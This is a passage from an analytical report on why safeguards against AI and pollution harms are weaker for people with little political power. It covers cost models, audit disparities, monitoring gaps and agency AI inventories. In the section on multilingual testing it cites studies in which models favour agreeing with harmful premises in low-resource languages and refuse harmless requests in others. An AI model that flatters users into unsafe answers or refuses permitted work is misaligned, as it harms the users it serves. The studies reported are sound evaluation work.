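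The meeting records partly support this. Ambassadors asked for specific exceptions and gave reasons, which suggests the exceptions were not the result of neglect. It is less clear whether voters chose them, because the ambassadors met behind closed doors and few voters could have known what their own government had asked for. According to an official who was there, negotiators in the final round started on the prohibitions at six in the morning, after a night of talks. A Parliament source told Maggiore and colleagues that the fight over national security was one of the toughest and that "we lost it".

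The objection also does little to weaken the political explanation. If voters tolerate weak safeguards at the border because they will never be subject to the systems used there, then the safeguards are still weak partly because the people who are subject to those systems cannot vote. The dispute is over whether this is wrong.

In *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), the American constitutional scholar John Hart Ely argued that courts should normally defer to elected legislatures because voters can remove legislators whose laws they dislike. That reason no longer holds when the political process breaks down, either because those in power shut others out to keep their own positions, or because everyone can vote but the majority keeps disadvantaging a minority out of a "prejudiced refusal to recognize commonalities of interest". In either case, Ely argued, judges should examine the law more strictly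 and in effect represent the people whom the political process failed to protect.

Ely was building on a footnote in *United States v. Carolene Products*, a 1938 Supreme Court case about an economic regulation. In that footnote, Justice Harlan Stone suggested that prejudice against "discrete and insular minorities" might call for "more searching" review than ordinary economic laws receive.

The theory bears on the objection because it distinguishes people who lost a vote from people who never had one. A citizen who dislikes police cameras can campaign against them and may win next time. The visa applicant in Lagos can't, so majority approval is a weaker justification for the profiling. The theory also helps explain why children need less help from judges than asylum seekers do. Every legislator has been a child, and many have children, but few have applied for asylum.

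Stricter review would still allow different rules for migrants, but governments would have to justify the difference. A government could fairly argue that the database should be non-public because criminals would exploit details of a live investigation. It would find it harder to explain why the public may not even know which kinds of tools border agencies use.

Katyal (2022), in *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, extends Ely's argument to AI. She thinks privatisation, prediction and automation together recreate the danger that worried Ely, because private developers build systems that govern minorities who had no part in designing them and often cannot see how they work. She proposes outside review of AI, judicial or similar, in which reviewers could recommend against using a system whose results reflect unequal opportunity.

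Part of her argument rests on comparing minorities' absence from training data to their absence from politics. The analogy is loose because the two problems have different remedies. Adding more Black faces to a training set may make face recognition more accurate for Black people, but it doesn't give them a say in whether the police use it on them.

Katyal's example from West Virginia is more persuasive. A vendor's secret algorithm cut a disabled woman's Medicaid funding from $130,000 to $72,000, too little for her to keep living in the family home. Politics had not protected her, but a federal court sided with her because she had no access to the algorithm's factors or the reasons for her result. The court relied on her right to a fair procedure, and did not need to find that disabled people lack political power. Katyal accepts that discrimination claims are harder, since an algorithm can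 disproportionately harm a minority without anyone intending it.

American courts have been most reluctant to apply this reasoning in federal immigration cases, which affect some of the people with the least political voice. In *Graham v. Richardson* (1971), the Supreme Court called noncitizens a prime example of a discrete and insular minority and stopped states from denying them welfare. Five years later, in *Mathews v. Diaz*, it let the federal government restrict their access to Medicare because Congress has broad power over immigration. US courts also generally refuse to review a consul's decision to deny a visa.

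European courts may do more. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, told Maggiore and colleagues that an exception in the AI Act does not make a practice legal, because national constitutions still protect fundamental rights. But a court can act only if somebody brings a case. Rosamunde van Brakel, a professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told them that public-sector AI often affects vulnerable people who are unable to complain or do not trust anyone to take a complaint seriously.

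Ely's theory may also direct judges to the wrong groups. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman argued in *Beyond Carolene Products* (1985) that minorities organise more easily when their members live close together and can readily recognise each other than when they are scattered and hard to identify, because scattered members struggle to find one another. People harmed by the same algorithm often have this difficulty. Claimants wrongly refused by the same software may share no neighbourhood, language or race, so a court that looks only for a discrete and insular minority could miss them.

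## How cost shapes safeguards

Political pressure can make a safeguard worth having, but someone still has to pay for it. Economists attribute much of poor people's greater exposure to pollution to costs, without assuming that companies want to harm them. Companies look for cheap sites, and poor people put up with more pollution in exchange for lower rent or a job. AI operators also weigh the cost of a safeguard against what it saves them, and those savings depend on whether people can contest the system's mistakes.

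### Why pollution goes where people are poor

*Environmental Justice: The Economics of Race, Place, and Pollution* (Banzhaf, Ma and Timmins, 2019) reviews the economic research. A factory needs inexpensive land, low-wage workers and good transport links, and poor people often live near all three. In a 2009 study cited in the review, Wolverton found that these factors explained where firms went better than the neighbourhood's make-up did. Even so, these factors may reflect older discrimination, for example if officials discriminated when choosing motorway and railway routes.

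Rents can also lead poor people to live near pollution. Suppose a flat near a factory costs $800 a month and a similar one in a cleaner district costs $1,000. To move, a household with an income of $2,000 a month would give up a sixth of the money it has left after rent, while one with $8,000 would give up less than 3%. Both may dislike the smoke equally, but the poorer household is more likely to stay. If the factory later cleans up, rents nearby may rise enough to leave tenants worse off than before.

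A company can also compensate its neighbours with cash, jobs or a new park, which gives it a reason to go where people will accept the least. Those places are usually poor, because an extra $1,000 matters more to people there. If residents can refuse, know how harmful the pollution is and bargain well, a deal should leave them no worse off. On this view, the distribution of income is unfair, not the deal. Banzhaf, Ma and Timmins admit that these conditions are strong assumptions.

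The evidence they cite suggests that bargaining power affects the price. Communities near landfills got higher fees from the operators when citizens took part in the negotiations. In Tarrant County, Texas, where gas companies paid homeowners for the right to drill, Black homeowners tended to get smaller payments than white homeowners with similar incomes. Their leases were also less likely to include protections against health and environmental risks. Hispanic homeowners did about as well as white ones, except in areas where many households spoke little English.

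Some officials have deliberately looked for people with little bargaining power. In 1984, consultants to California's waste management board described the communities least likely to protest a waste site. They listed people with low incomes, people without a college education, Catholics and people who did not belong to voluntary associations.

### The World Bank memo

The bluntest statement of the economic argument is in a memo that Lawrence Summers (1991) signed as chief economist of the World Bank, which lends to developing countries. The leaked passage, known as *The Lawrence Summers Memo*, proposes that the Bank encourage polluting industries to move to poor countries. It gives three reasons:

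- Illness and death cost the least where wages are lowest, if the cost is measured in lost earnings.
- The first units of pollution probably do little harm, so countries with clean air can take more at a low cost.
- People care more about a clean environment as they get richer. A tiny increase in the risk of prostate cancer matters less in a country where many children die before the age of five.

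The passage describes the logic of dumping toxic waste in the country with the lowest wages as "impeccable".

According to Harvard Magazine's *Toxic Memo* (2001), the economist Lant Pritchett wrote the passage as an ironic aside. He was criticising a draft World Bank report that said free trade would necessarily help the environment in developing countries. Pritchett says somebody removed the context before leaking the memo. Summers later called its basic sentiment "obviously all wrong".

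Even if Pritchett was joking, the argument deserves an answer because it follows from standard methods in economics. One objection is that lost earnings are a poor measure of harm. An illness that stops someone working for ten years would cost $20,000 where people earn $2,000 a year and $500,000 where they earn $50,000, although both patients lose ten years of work. The low figure reflects the patient's wage and doesn't measure how much the illness matters to the patient.

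Another problem is that the people harmed may not be compensated. Hausman and McPherson (2006), in *Pollution Transfers and School Vouchers*, accept that a poor country could gain by taking pollution in return for payment. Without payment, the move benefits one side and harms the other. Cost-benefit analysis would still tend to favour it, because the winners only need to gain enough to be able to compensate the losers, even if they never do. EnvJustice's *Lawrence Summers' Principle* (2013) recounts that the ecological economist Joan Martinez-Alier summed up the memo's principle as "the poor sell cheap", though people who receive nothing are not selling anything.

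Payment can also go to people who bear little of the harm. In 1988 a company proposed building a toxic waste incinerator near Kettleman City, a California town where 90% of residents were Hispanic. Kings County initially approved the project, which would have brought the county $7 million a year. The county would have spread that money over 1,400 square miles, while most of the harm would have fallen on the town.

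The memo mentions objections based on rights, morality and missing markets, but argues that people could use them against every World Bank proposal for freer trade. That does not rebut the objections, though it may be a reason to check whether those proposals compensate the people they hurt.

### When a safeguard pays for itself

An AI operator that cares only about money will buy a safeguard if it costs less than the harm the operator expects to have to pay for otherwise. Let H be the total harm from the system's errors, s the share of that harm the safeguard would prevent, and q the share that people successfully contest, so that the operator has to pay for it. The operator buys a safeguard with cost C if:

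C < q × s × H

Suppose a system makes 1,000 errors a year and each costs somebody $5,000, for a total of $5 million. A safeguard that costs $1 million a year and prevents 80% of the errors would avoid $4 million of harm.

| Harm successfully contested | Operator saves | Operator's decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | $2 million | Buys the safeguard |
| 25% | $1 million | Breaks even |
| 5% | $200,000 | Does not buy it |

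In every row, the safeguard's benefit is four times its cost, but the operator buys it only if people successfully contest more than a quarter of the harm. If a challenge takes four steps and a group has a 70% chance of clearing each one, the group would successfully contest about 24% of the harm, just too little for the operator to buy the safeguard.

Cost and the ability to contest therefore matter here only in combination, so they are not rival explanations. A regulator could get the operator to protect people who contest 5% of the harm by making it easier for them to win, by finding a safeguard that costs less than $200,000, or by making the operator pay more than five times the harm whenever it loses. But if courts base compensation on lost wages, the operator has less reason to protect low earners even when they are just as likely to win, and the memo's first reason would then apply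 to AI.

Group size matters too. If the system affected a tenth as many people, it would make about 100 errors, and the same safeguard would prevent only $400,000 of harm. At $1 million, it would cost the operator more than it saved, even if every victim won. A small group can therefore go without an expensive safeguard for reasons unrelated to its power, unless the operator can spread the cost across several groups.

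Public agencies run many of the AI systems used on people with little power, and these agencies usually worry more about budgets than liability. Compensation for harm may come from a central government fund, while the agency pays for staff and software from its own budget.

A benefits agency can even save money through its mistakes. If the 1,000 errors are wrongly refused payments of $5,000 each, the government keeps the money unless the claimant wins an appeal. Even if every claimant won, preventing 800 errors would not reduce the total paid in benefits. It would only save the cost of 800 appeals, so a $1 million safeguard would save money only if each appeal cost more than $1,250. Officials may still buy the safeguard because the law requires it or because they want to get decisions right, but they have little financial reason to. Expected savings were part of what made Robodebt attractive.

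### Cheap audits and expensive ones

Tax audits are a useful test because the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) chooses whom to audit and tracks how much staff time audits take. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) analysed about 148 million tax returns for 2014, of which the IRS had audited about 780,000. The IRS does not record race, so they used names and neighbourhoods to estimate the probability that each taxpayer was Black, and checked their method against North Carolina voter records. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The results were similar for other years between 2010 and 2018.

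About 70% of the racial gap in audit rates came from unequal rates among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to workers on low and middle incomes. Only about a fifth arose because the IRS audits these claimants more than most other taxpayers and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit. The IRS selects most of its audits of claimants automatically, without using race. The amount of unreported tax did not explain the difference among claimants, because the IRS audited Black claimants more often than others who had underpaid by similar amounts.

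To find the cause, Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers to simulate other ways of choosing whom to audit. The table shows the share of credit claimants audited under each method.

| Method | Black claimants | Other claimants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Target predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Target all predicted underpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |

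The simulation that targets overclaimed credits comes close to what the IRS did. Overclaims often involve a child who does not meet the rules, a mistake more common among Black claimants. The largest amounts of unpaid tax came from people who hid so much business income that they appeared to qualify for the credit, and these people were disproportionately not Black.

Audits of claimants with substantial business income cost the IRS an average of $369.70 each, 16 times the $23.09 average for other claimants. If the agency targeted all underpaid tax and audited the same number of claimants, its costs would rise almost tenfold, and the average underpaid tax on the selected returns would rise from about $6,000 to $10,200.

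The extra tax would greatly exceed the extra cost, so saving money for the government as a whole does not explain the current approach well. But on these averages, audits would find less tax per dollar spent. An agency that cannot hire more examiners has a reason to stick with cheap audits, even though the government would gain by paying for expensive ones.

This makes cost a plausible cause of the racial gap, but the study does not show that the IRS chose its target to save money. Politics also contributed, since the high audit rate for the credit dates to a 1997 deal in which House Republicans and the Clinton administration kept the credit funded in return for stricter enforcement. Prediction errors probably widened the gap too. For example, the birth records the IRS uses were more often missing the father's name for children claimed by Black taxpayers.

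The audits are also cheap partly because many people do not contest them. The IRS conducts 94% of its audits of credit claimants by mail and starts about two thirds of them before it pays the refund. If a claimant does not reply, it usually refuses the credit, and such cases cost it the least. Black taxpayers are less likely to reply, but people who do not reply may still be eligible. They may not have understood the letter or been able to find the right documents. When the IRS wrongly refuses them the credit, the case costs it little and is unlikely to cause trouble later.

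### The cost of making AI safe in another language

With language, the main question is whether developers spend enough on safety for people who bring in little revenue. Government AI institutes from several countries jointly tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two models anyone can download, in ten languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Safeguards were generally slightly weaker in languages other than English, though within about 10–15% of the English results.

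A larger gap appears in languages that are almost absent from training data. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, tested six fairly small open models in 38 languages. They gave each model a prompt with a harmful, biased or simply opinionated premise, along with two ready-made replies, one that agreed and one that politely disagreed or refused. They then compared the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) that the model assigned to each reply.

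Models preferred the agreeing reply more often in five languages with very little training data, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, than in widely used languages such as Spanish and Chinese. The gap ranged from 11.1 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B to 36.4 points for Sarvam-M, and was about as large for dangerous topics, such as illegal activities, as for harmless ones. Several models preferred the agreeing reply on dangerous topics more than 70% of the time in the languages with the least training data.

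These figures do not measure how often users would receive unsafe answers, because the models did not write their own replies. Poor comprehension may also explain part of the gap, since a model that understood nothing might pick the agreeing reply about half the time, but poor comprehension is less likely to explain rates above 70%. Both studies tested models well behind the best ones available in late 2026, so the gap in those leading models could be smaller.

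Having many speakers has not closed the gap for South Asian languages. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested models in 12 languages with more than 1.2 billion speakers in total. The rate of safe answers varied by more than 17% between languages, and safety judgements of the same prompt were consistent across languages only 12.8% of the time. Some models missed unsafe content, while others refused harmless requests in languages with little training data, so speakers can get worse service without better protection.

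Much of the cost of testing a language is the same however many people use it. For the government institutes' test, translators and native speakers had to prepare about 700 prompts per language, and people checked the answers. Vij and colleagues found that literal translation was not good enough and that automated grading still needed human oversight. If a full test cost $100,000, that would be ten cents per user for a language with a million users and a tenth of a cent for one with 100 million. A company that compares this cost with its revenue from each language will test languages with few users last.

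Two of Shah and colleagues' results suggest that spending helps. Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M had training aimed at particular languages, and both were about as safe in the 14 languages with moderate or limited training data as in the most widely used ones. Both still did much worse in the five least-covered languages. The safety gap for less common languages therefore seems to depend on where developers invest, rather than being unavoidable.

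But lack of power cannot explain the whole gap. In the institutes' test, safeguards also lagged in Japanese and Mandarin, whose speakers include many wealthy customers and have governments that can pressure companies. Developers who start with English may leave some weakness in every other language. To separate cost from power, researchers could compare languages with similar numbers of speakers but different levels of wealth and political influence.

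High costs also make it harder for outsiders to find the problem. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 African projects that evaluated AI and the joint tests run by government institutes. African researchers often supplied data, language skills and test questions, while institutions elsewhere controlled the computing power and access to models. Kenya's institute progressed from checking answers to designing tasks, but there is no record of it running the models itself. Models also tend to split words in less common languages into more pieces, which makes each answer more expensive to produce. Someone who cannot afford to test a model will struggle to prove it is unsafe, so a high C can also lower q.

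### When there is no money for human review

Testing costs about the same however many decisions a system makes, but the cost of human review rises with every decision. An agency that spends ten minutes reviewing each of 100,000 cases needs about ten full-time reviewers. An agency under budget pressure can save more by cutting review for welfare claimants, whom it handles in bulk, than for a small number of complex business applications.

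Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the US Agriculture Department, said in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because budget cuts had left his department without the resources or contract support to do it (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He was talking about AI tools on the department's computer networks, and wanted to give them minimal privileges and monitor them continuously. He was not proposing to let software decide food aid claims alone.

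His comments show how a safeguard can become unaffordable even when the risk and people's legal rights stay the same. They don't show that powerless people lose it first. That would happen if an agency kept its reviewers where complaints were loudest, but not if it cut review equally for everyone.

### Safeguards that cost almost nothing

Cost is a weak excuse for not telling people that AI helped make a decision about them. Agencies already send letters when they refuse a benefit, and adding a sentence costs almost nothing. They do have to track which decisions involved AI, but they need that information anyway to monitor the system. Yet in 2025 OMB dropped its requirement that agencies notify people.

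In Kettleman City, about 40% of residents spoke no English. Officials gave inadequate public notice of the incinerator plans, provided translators only grudgingly and held meetings in hard-to-reach places. Proper notice and a few translators would have cost very little compared with the $7 million a year the county expected. Banzhaf, Ma and Timmins conclude that keeping residents poorly informed was part of a strategy to discourage them from taking part.

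The consequences of sending a notice might explain such behaviour, though its price can't. In the earlier example, an operator pays $250,000 a year when people successfully contest 5% of $5 million in harm. If a notice that costs $10,000 to send raises that share to 25%, the operator's bill for harm rises to $1.25 million. Unlike a test that prevents errors, the notice makes the operator pay for more of them, so an operator that cares only about money would rather not send it, however little it costs.

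Researchers could test whether fear of legal claims stops agencies from disclosing their software by studying agencies that face little risk of a successful challenge. US courts rarely review visa refusals, for instance, so telling applicants about the software would probably cost the government little in lawsuits. If such an agency still doesn't tell them, secrecy, habit or indifference is a more likely explanation than money.

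## How missing information hides harm

When nobody notices an error, the operator faces no consequences and no politician loses votes. Regulators can search for errors or wait for complaints. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) compares searching to a police patrol and waiting for complaints to a fire alarm.

The political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz were writing about how the US Congress supervises federal agencies. On a patrol, legislators examine part of an agency's work on their own initiative, for example through audits and hearings. In a fire-alarm system, legislators give citizens and interest groups ways to see what an agency does and to object, and step in when somebody does. Patrols are expensive and often find nothing wrong. With alarms, the people affected do most of the searching, so McCubbins and Schwartz argued that a Congress that ran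 few patrols was not necessarily neglecting its job.

Complaint-driven oversight works only if people who are harmed raise the alarm. Hall and Miler (2008) describe McCubbins and Schwartz as believing that groups with a grievance "will invariably sound" the alarm. That assumption is fair for a trade association, which pays staff to read new rules, but poor for people who do not know that an agency's software rated them a fraud risk. Others know but are afraid to complain, as prisoners and undocumented immigrants often are.

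### Equal errors, unequal complaints

Suppose an AI system decides 10,000 cases a year for each of two groups and gets 5% wrong in both. People complain about 20% of the wrong decisions in group A and 2% in group B. The regulator can check 1,100 files a year and divides them between the groups in proportion to complaints.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong decisions | 500 | 500 |
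| Complaints | 100 | 10 |
| Files inspectors check the next year | 1,000 | 100 |
| Errors inspectors find | 50 | 5 |

The inspectors find ten times as many errors in group A, which seems to confirm the complaints. If the regulator uses these findings to plan the next year's checks, it will again check 1,000 files in group A and 100 in group B. The split would stay the same every year, even if nobody ever complained again.

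The regulator could discover its mistake by dividing each group's errors by its number of files, since inspectors found errors in 5% of the files in both groups. But if it had sent every inspector to group A, it would have no files from group B to compare.

Over time, unequal attention can leave one group with more harm than the other. Suppose the inspections push the operator to cut group A's error rate to 3%. Group A now has 300 wrong decisions a year and group B still has 500, but group A makes 60 complaints and group B makes 10. Group B's error rate would have to reach 30% before its members complained as often as group A's.

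A regulator can adjust for the fact that some people complain less than others, but it first needs to estimate how many people stay silent, and it cannot do that from complaints alone.

Records can also reinforce themselves within a single system. The immigration lawyer Mackler (2026) writes in *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* that Hurricane Score, ICE's retired tool for predicting which immigrants would abscond, took into account how closely ICE was already monitoring a person. Closer monitoring made a high score more likely, which could then justify even closer monitoring.

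### Where officials put air monitors

An air monitor records pollution whether or not the neighbours complain, but the officials who decide where to put it have a reason not to find the dirtiest air. In the United States, state and local agencies choose the sites for most monitors and run them, within federal guidelines. If the readings are too high, EPA can declare that the county fails the national standard. Factories there then face more inspections and larger fines, and the area can eventually lose federal money for roads.

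Most counties in the 48 contiguous US states have no monitor for fine particles. *Equity in the Distribution of Regulatory PM2.5 Monitors* (Haskell-Craig, Josey and colleagues, 2024) counted 612 counties with one in 2022, out of 3,107. It also cites evidence that high readings help the people who live nearby. In counties where monitors recorded high levels, fine particles fell by an average of 0.47 to 2.77 micrograms per cubic metre over three years. The annual limit in the 2000s was 15 micrograms per cubic metre.

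Grainger and Schreiber (2019), in *Discrimination in Ambient Air Pollution Monitoring?*, tested whether income and race affect where monitors are placed. They divided the map into small squares and compared the location of monitors with satellite estimates of nitrogen dioxide, a gas that comes mostly from burning fuel. Overall, monitors were at least as common in poor or Black areas as elsewhere, and they were slightly more common there with other factors held constant.

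In counties that failed the federal standard, officials were more likely to monitor a polluted square if it was poor. This difference almost disappeared in counties that met the standard. Those counties had the most to lose from a bad reading, so officials may have avoided monitoring pollution hotspots where residents were least likely to object. The pattern could also have a more innocent explanation, such as officials placing their few monitors where they already knew the air was bad.

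Other studies disagree about whether monitors are unequally distributed. Haskell-Craig and colleagues measured the distance from each of about 82,000 census tracts to the nearest fine-particle monitor. After controlling for pollution and population density, they found that distance was mostly weakly or insignificantly linked to race and poverty, though poorer rural tracts were farther from a monitor. The University of Utah's *Whose air quality are we monitoring?* describes a study that found disparities for every non-white group, the largest for Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders. Haskell-Craig and colleagues left out Hawaii and Alaska, which may explain part of the disagreement.

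Distance is also a crude measure when most counties with a monitor have only one, and a national average can hide differences in where those monitors are. Lexington, Kentucky, and Greensboro, North Carolina, are about the same size and have one fine-particle monitor each, but only Lexington's is in and near neighbourhoods with many Black residents.

### When the monitors are off

Officials and polluters can also influence what a monitor records through the timing of pollution. Many particle monitors used to run only one day in six, on dates that EPA published a year in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to check the air around nearly 1,200 of these sites between 2001 and 2013. Pollution was 1.6% higher on days when the monitors were off. After months in which particle levels exceeded the annual limit, the gap was more than 7%.

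Zou makes a strong case that this was deliberate. The gap did not appear around monitors that ran every day, and it disappeared when officials retired a monitor. Cities were also about 10% more likely to issue an air quality warning, which asks people to drive less and save energy, on days when the monitors were running. Large gaps were more common in counties with many wood product factories, which often have spare capacity and can more easily shift production between days.

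Some local governments may switch off air monitors when they expect high pollution. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) found that a monitor in Jersey City took a third fewer samples on days when officials had warned of bad air. Tests of more than 1,300 monitors then found groups with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. That is a small minority of the country's cities, so most agencies do not seem to do this.

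Satellite estimates have errors too. Meredith Fowlie, an economist at Berkeley, called them "informed guesses" in Undark's *States May Seek to Hide Air Pollution From EPA, Experts Suggest* (2022). *Bringing Satellite-Based Air Quality Estimates Down to Earth* (Fowlie, Rubin and Walker, 2019) found that conclusions about which areas break the standard become much less certain once researchers allow for these errors. This is a bigger problem for Grainger and Schreiber, who compared different places, than for Zou, who compared the same place on different days. But Zou did not test whether the gap between days was larger in poor or minority areas, so his results show that people manipulate the measurements but not who suffers most from it.

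### Measurements that officials discounted

Some people living beside refineries and chemical plants have collected their own evidence. In the 1990s, activists in northern California developed the "bucket", a cheap homemade air sampler, and it spread to other industrial areas. Officials have often refused to act on such results. At an EPA training event in 2015, a campaigner from Houston said that regulators had dismissed his group's study because it had not used a federally approved method. In 2018, an air quality official in the San Francisco Bay Area told residents that their low-cost sensor data were useful but could not support regulatory action, because he expected any action to end in a lawsuit.

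The official's concern was reasonable, because a company would attack weak data in court. But the approved methods can miss the short releases that residents care about. EPA's guidance told community groups to sample on a schedule, which is the right way to measure average pollution, but a flare or a leak may last only minutes or hours. Bucket users therefore sample when the smell reaches at least seven on a scale of one to ten. Their samples would overstate average pollution, but they can capture the worst hours, which the official average would hide.

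Demands for more data can also delay action. According to one campaigner, refineries in southern California delayed a rule on their emissions by arguing that regulators needed more air monitoring first.

In Norco, Louisiana, residents of a Black neighbourhood called Diamond collected air samples in buckets to support their demand that Shell buy their homes. Shell said its own studies had found no harm to health and refused to discuss health in the negotiations. But in 2002, under pressure from international activists, it offered to buy the homes it had left out of an earlier offer. The residents got most of what they wanted without persuading Shell that their evidence was right, although the samples may have helped attract the activists.

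### What visa applicants can find out

Canada's immigration department uses software to sort applications for temporary resident visas, including those for family visits. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared what the government has published about this system with what applicants say about their experience. They analysed the department's impact assessment and a review by Canada's National Research Council. They also collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration, used software to group them by topic, and closely read the roughly 5% that were about this type of visa.

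An applicant who found the official documents could learn a fair amount about the system. It sorts applications by complexity and automatically decides that some applicants are eligible. It cannot refuse anyone, and an officer makes every final decision. The model is a decision tree, which is a series of simple tests. When reviewers suggested trying more complex models, the department kept the decision tree, partly because people can follow it.

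The documents give little detail on which facts about an applicant the system uses, how it defines a complex case or how the sorting affects the wait. Only nine of the assessment's 65 questions about risk call for a long written answer. The department says it has tested for bias and keeps records of changes, but much of this material is not public. The assessment mentions bias testing by gender but has little on nationality or wealth, which applicants were worried about.

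Visa applicants on Reddit tried to work out the rules from one another's results. One described a friend who had C$1,500 for a four-hour stopover in Canada and was refused a visa because of his finances. Others asked whether a US visa would speed things up, or compared their own waits with the official processing time. Sharing results probably helps people with common problems more than those with unusual ones, who find fewer cases like their own.

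The posts are not a representative sample of applicants and cannot show that the software caused any particular refusal or delay. Officers wrote the refusals, so their vagueness may have nothing to do with AI. Das and colleagues also did not compare these applicants with people who have more power, such as Canadian citizens applying for a benefit.

The study is more useful for showing why complaints would not reveal this system's errors. If the software wrongly treats a simple application as complex, the only effect on the applicant may be a longer wait. The applicant gets no letter about the mistake and cannot tell whether the delay comes from an error or a busy office. The department could sort thousands of applications wrongly and receive almost no complaints about sorting.

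### Tools missing from public lists

US agencies publish inventories of their AI, but these can be incomplete. In May 2024, ICE had about 42 AI tools in its internal records, while Homeland Security's public inventory listed 23, according to Mackler, who used documents that three immigrant rights groups obtained through a lawsuit. Some of the difference may come from tools that ICE was not using. Customs and Border Protection had about 75 systems in similar records, 62 of them active, and its public list now has roughly 60. But Homeland Security's inspector general found 66 AI uses that officials had left out of public reporting without a formal justification, EconoTimes reports.

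A tool can also appear in the inventory with the wrong status. ICE had listed a translation tool for immigration interviews as not yet deployed, but in July 2026 it corrected the entry to show that the tool had been in use since June 2025, FedScoop reported. For about a year, a lawyer who checked the inventory would have had no reason to ask whether software had translated a client's answers.

Translation errors are especially hard to report. When an officer needs software to interview someone who speaks no English, neither of them can check the translation against the original answer. If the software gets a date wrong, the officer may think the person is lying, and neither would know there was an error to report.

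Homeland Security also made mistakes about tools that were not used on immigrants. It had listed a Coast Guard tool for spotting people in distress in the water as a pilot, although the tool had been operational since September 2024. The department had no obvious reason to hide that tool from the people it might rescue, so careless record-keeping explains at least some of the errors.

Asylum applications provide clearer evidence of deliberate secrecy. US Citizenship and Immigration Services, which decides many asylum claims, uses software to flag applications for extra scrutiny. Mackler reports that, according to the agency's training materials, applicants are not told about a flag and officers need special permission to raise the software's findings in an interview. An applicant with an innocent explanation may therefore never get the chance to give it.

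### Disclosure and evasion

Public registers mostly help people who have the time and skill to use them, such as journalists and lawyers. An asylum seeker can still benefit if their lawyer checks the register, but not if the relevant part is closed to the public, as it is for migration systems under the EU AI Act. A personal notice reaches people who have no lawyer, but it does little for someone who cannot read it, has no way to appeal or is afraid to.

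Agencies argue that disclosure would also help people evade enforcement. This can happen, as when polluters in Zou's study took advantage of a public calendar. But secrecy can encourage gaming too. Das and colleagues suggest that visa applicants who have to guess at the criteria may present themselves misleadingly to fit their guesses, which gives officers more to verify.

The risk of helping fraudsters depends on what an agency discloses. Telling the public that a tool exists and how often it is wrong helps them little. It is riskier to tell an asylum applicant which passage the software flagged, because a dishonest adviser could use that information to rewrite the next application. But an honest applicant may need the same information to answer the suspicion. One compromise would be to give it to an independent reviewer who can question the applicant without revealing how the software works.

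More frequent checks may do more than secrecy to prevent evasion. Where particle monitors ran every third day instead of every sixth, Zou found that pollution differed by less than 0.3% between monitored and unmonitored days, a statistically insignificant gap, even though those dates were also public. But EPA estimated in 1993 that a particle monitoring site cost about $41,000 a year if it ran every day, compared with about $21,000 if it ran every sixth day.

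A regulator could check AI decisions at random. In the example of groups A and B, 400 random files from either group would contain about 20 errors. Checking them would be enough to estimate each group's error rate to within about two percentage points, however few people complained.

### Is missing information a cause of its own?

If officials hide information because the people affected are powerless, then missing information is one way that weak political voice harms people. Hausman and Stolper argue in *Inequality, Information Failures, and Air Pollution* that missing information can also cause inequality by itself. Suppose a factory makes noise and releases an odorless toxic gas. Rich families pay to live somewhere quieter and so avoid the gas without knowing about it. Poor families accept the noise in return for lower rent, but the discount does not compensate them for the gas. They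 breathe more of it, even though everybody is equally ignorant and nobody has hidden anything from the poor in particular.

A visa applicant who hires a lawyer to tidy up the paperwork might avoid small inconsistencies that AI software treats as warning signs, even though neither of them knows about the software.

In other cases, officials choose what to measure or publish, so the missing information seems to result from their power. Homeland Security decides for itself which AI tools are too sensitive to list. In Houston, regulators would not use information that residents had collected. The unrecorded pollution violations in Hispanic areas could fit either explanation.

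Researchers could separate the effects of missing information from those of lacking power by changing only what people know. An agency could tell a randomly chosen half of its applicants that software had helped to assess them and what it had found. If missing information is the main obstacle, more of the notified applicants than the others should get errors corrected, even in groups with no organised support. If notified applicants find errors but still cannot get them corrected, a lack of power is probably the larger problem.

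Researchers could separately test whether officials leave errors uncorrected because they don't know about them, by auditing a sample of decisions and giving the results privately to the agency. Officials who hadn't known about the errors should start to fix them. If they act only after the results become public, they lacked pressure. Studying hard-to-notice errors that affect politically powerful groups, such as cancers that software misses in veterans, would also help. If those errors go uncorrected too, political voice is not enough without information.

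Missing information probably explains delays in fixing some systems but not others. EPA knew about the hundreds of serious air violations that had stayed on its list for years, and ICE reported that Mobile Fortify lacked safeguards, so ignorance cannot explain the delay in either case. But ICE may not know how often its translation tool gets an answer wrong. If the agency keeps recordings of its interviews, a few bilingual listeners could find out.

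## How officials use discretion over AI rules

Officials often decide for themselves whether a rule covers an AI tool, so they may not have to provide any safeguards even when they know the tool is risky. If this discretion explains why safeguards are weak for people who cannot object, we would expect officials to use it most readily where they think no one will challenge them.

Under OMB's 2025 memo, agencies can avoid the minimum practices for high-impact AI in several ways. Most go through the agency's chief AI officer, whose job also includes promoting AI there.

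| What officials do | What OMB requires | Must the agency publish a reason? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge that a listed use is not high-impact | Written notice to the chief AI officer | Yes, in summary |
| Run the system as a pilot | Limited scale and duration, and the chief AI officer's approval | No |
| Mark a practice "not applicable" | No set procedure | No |
| Waive a practice | A written risk assessment, yearly renewal and a report to OMB | Yes, in summary |
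| Keep using a system that breaks the rules | Not allowed | Not relevant |

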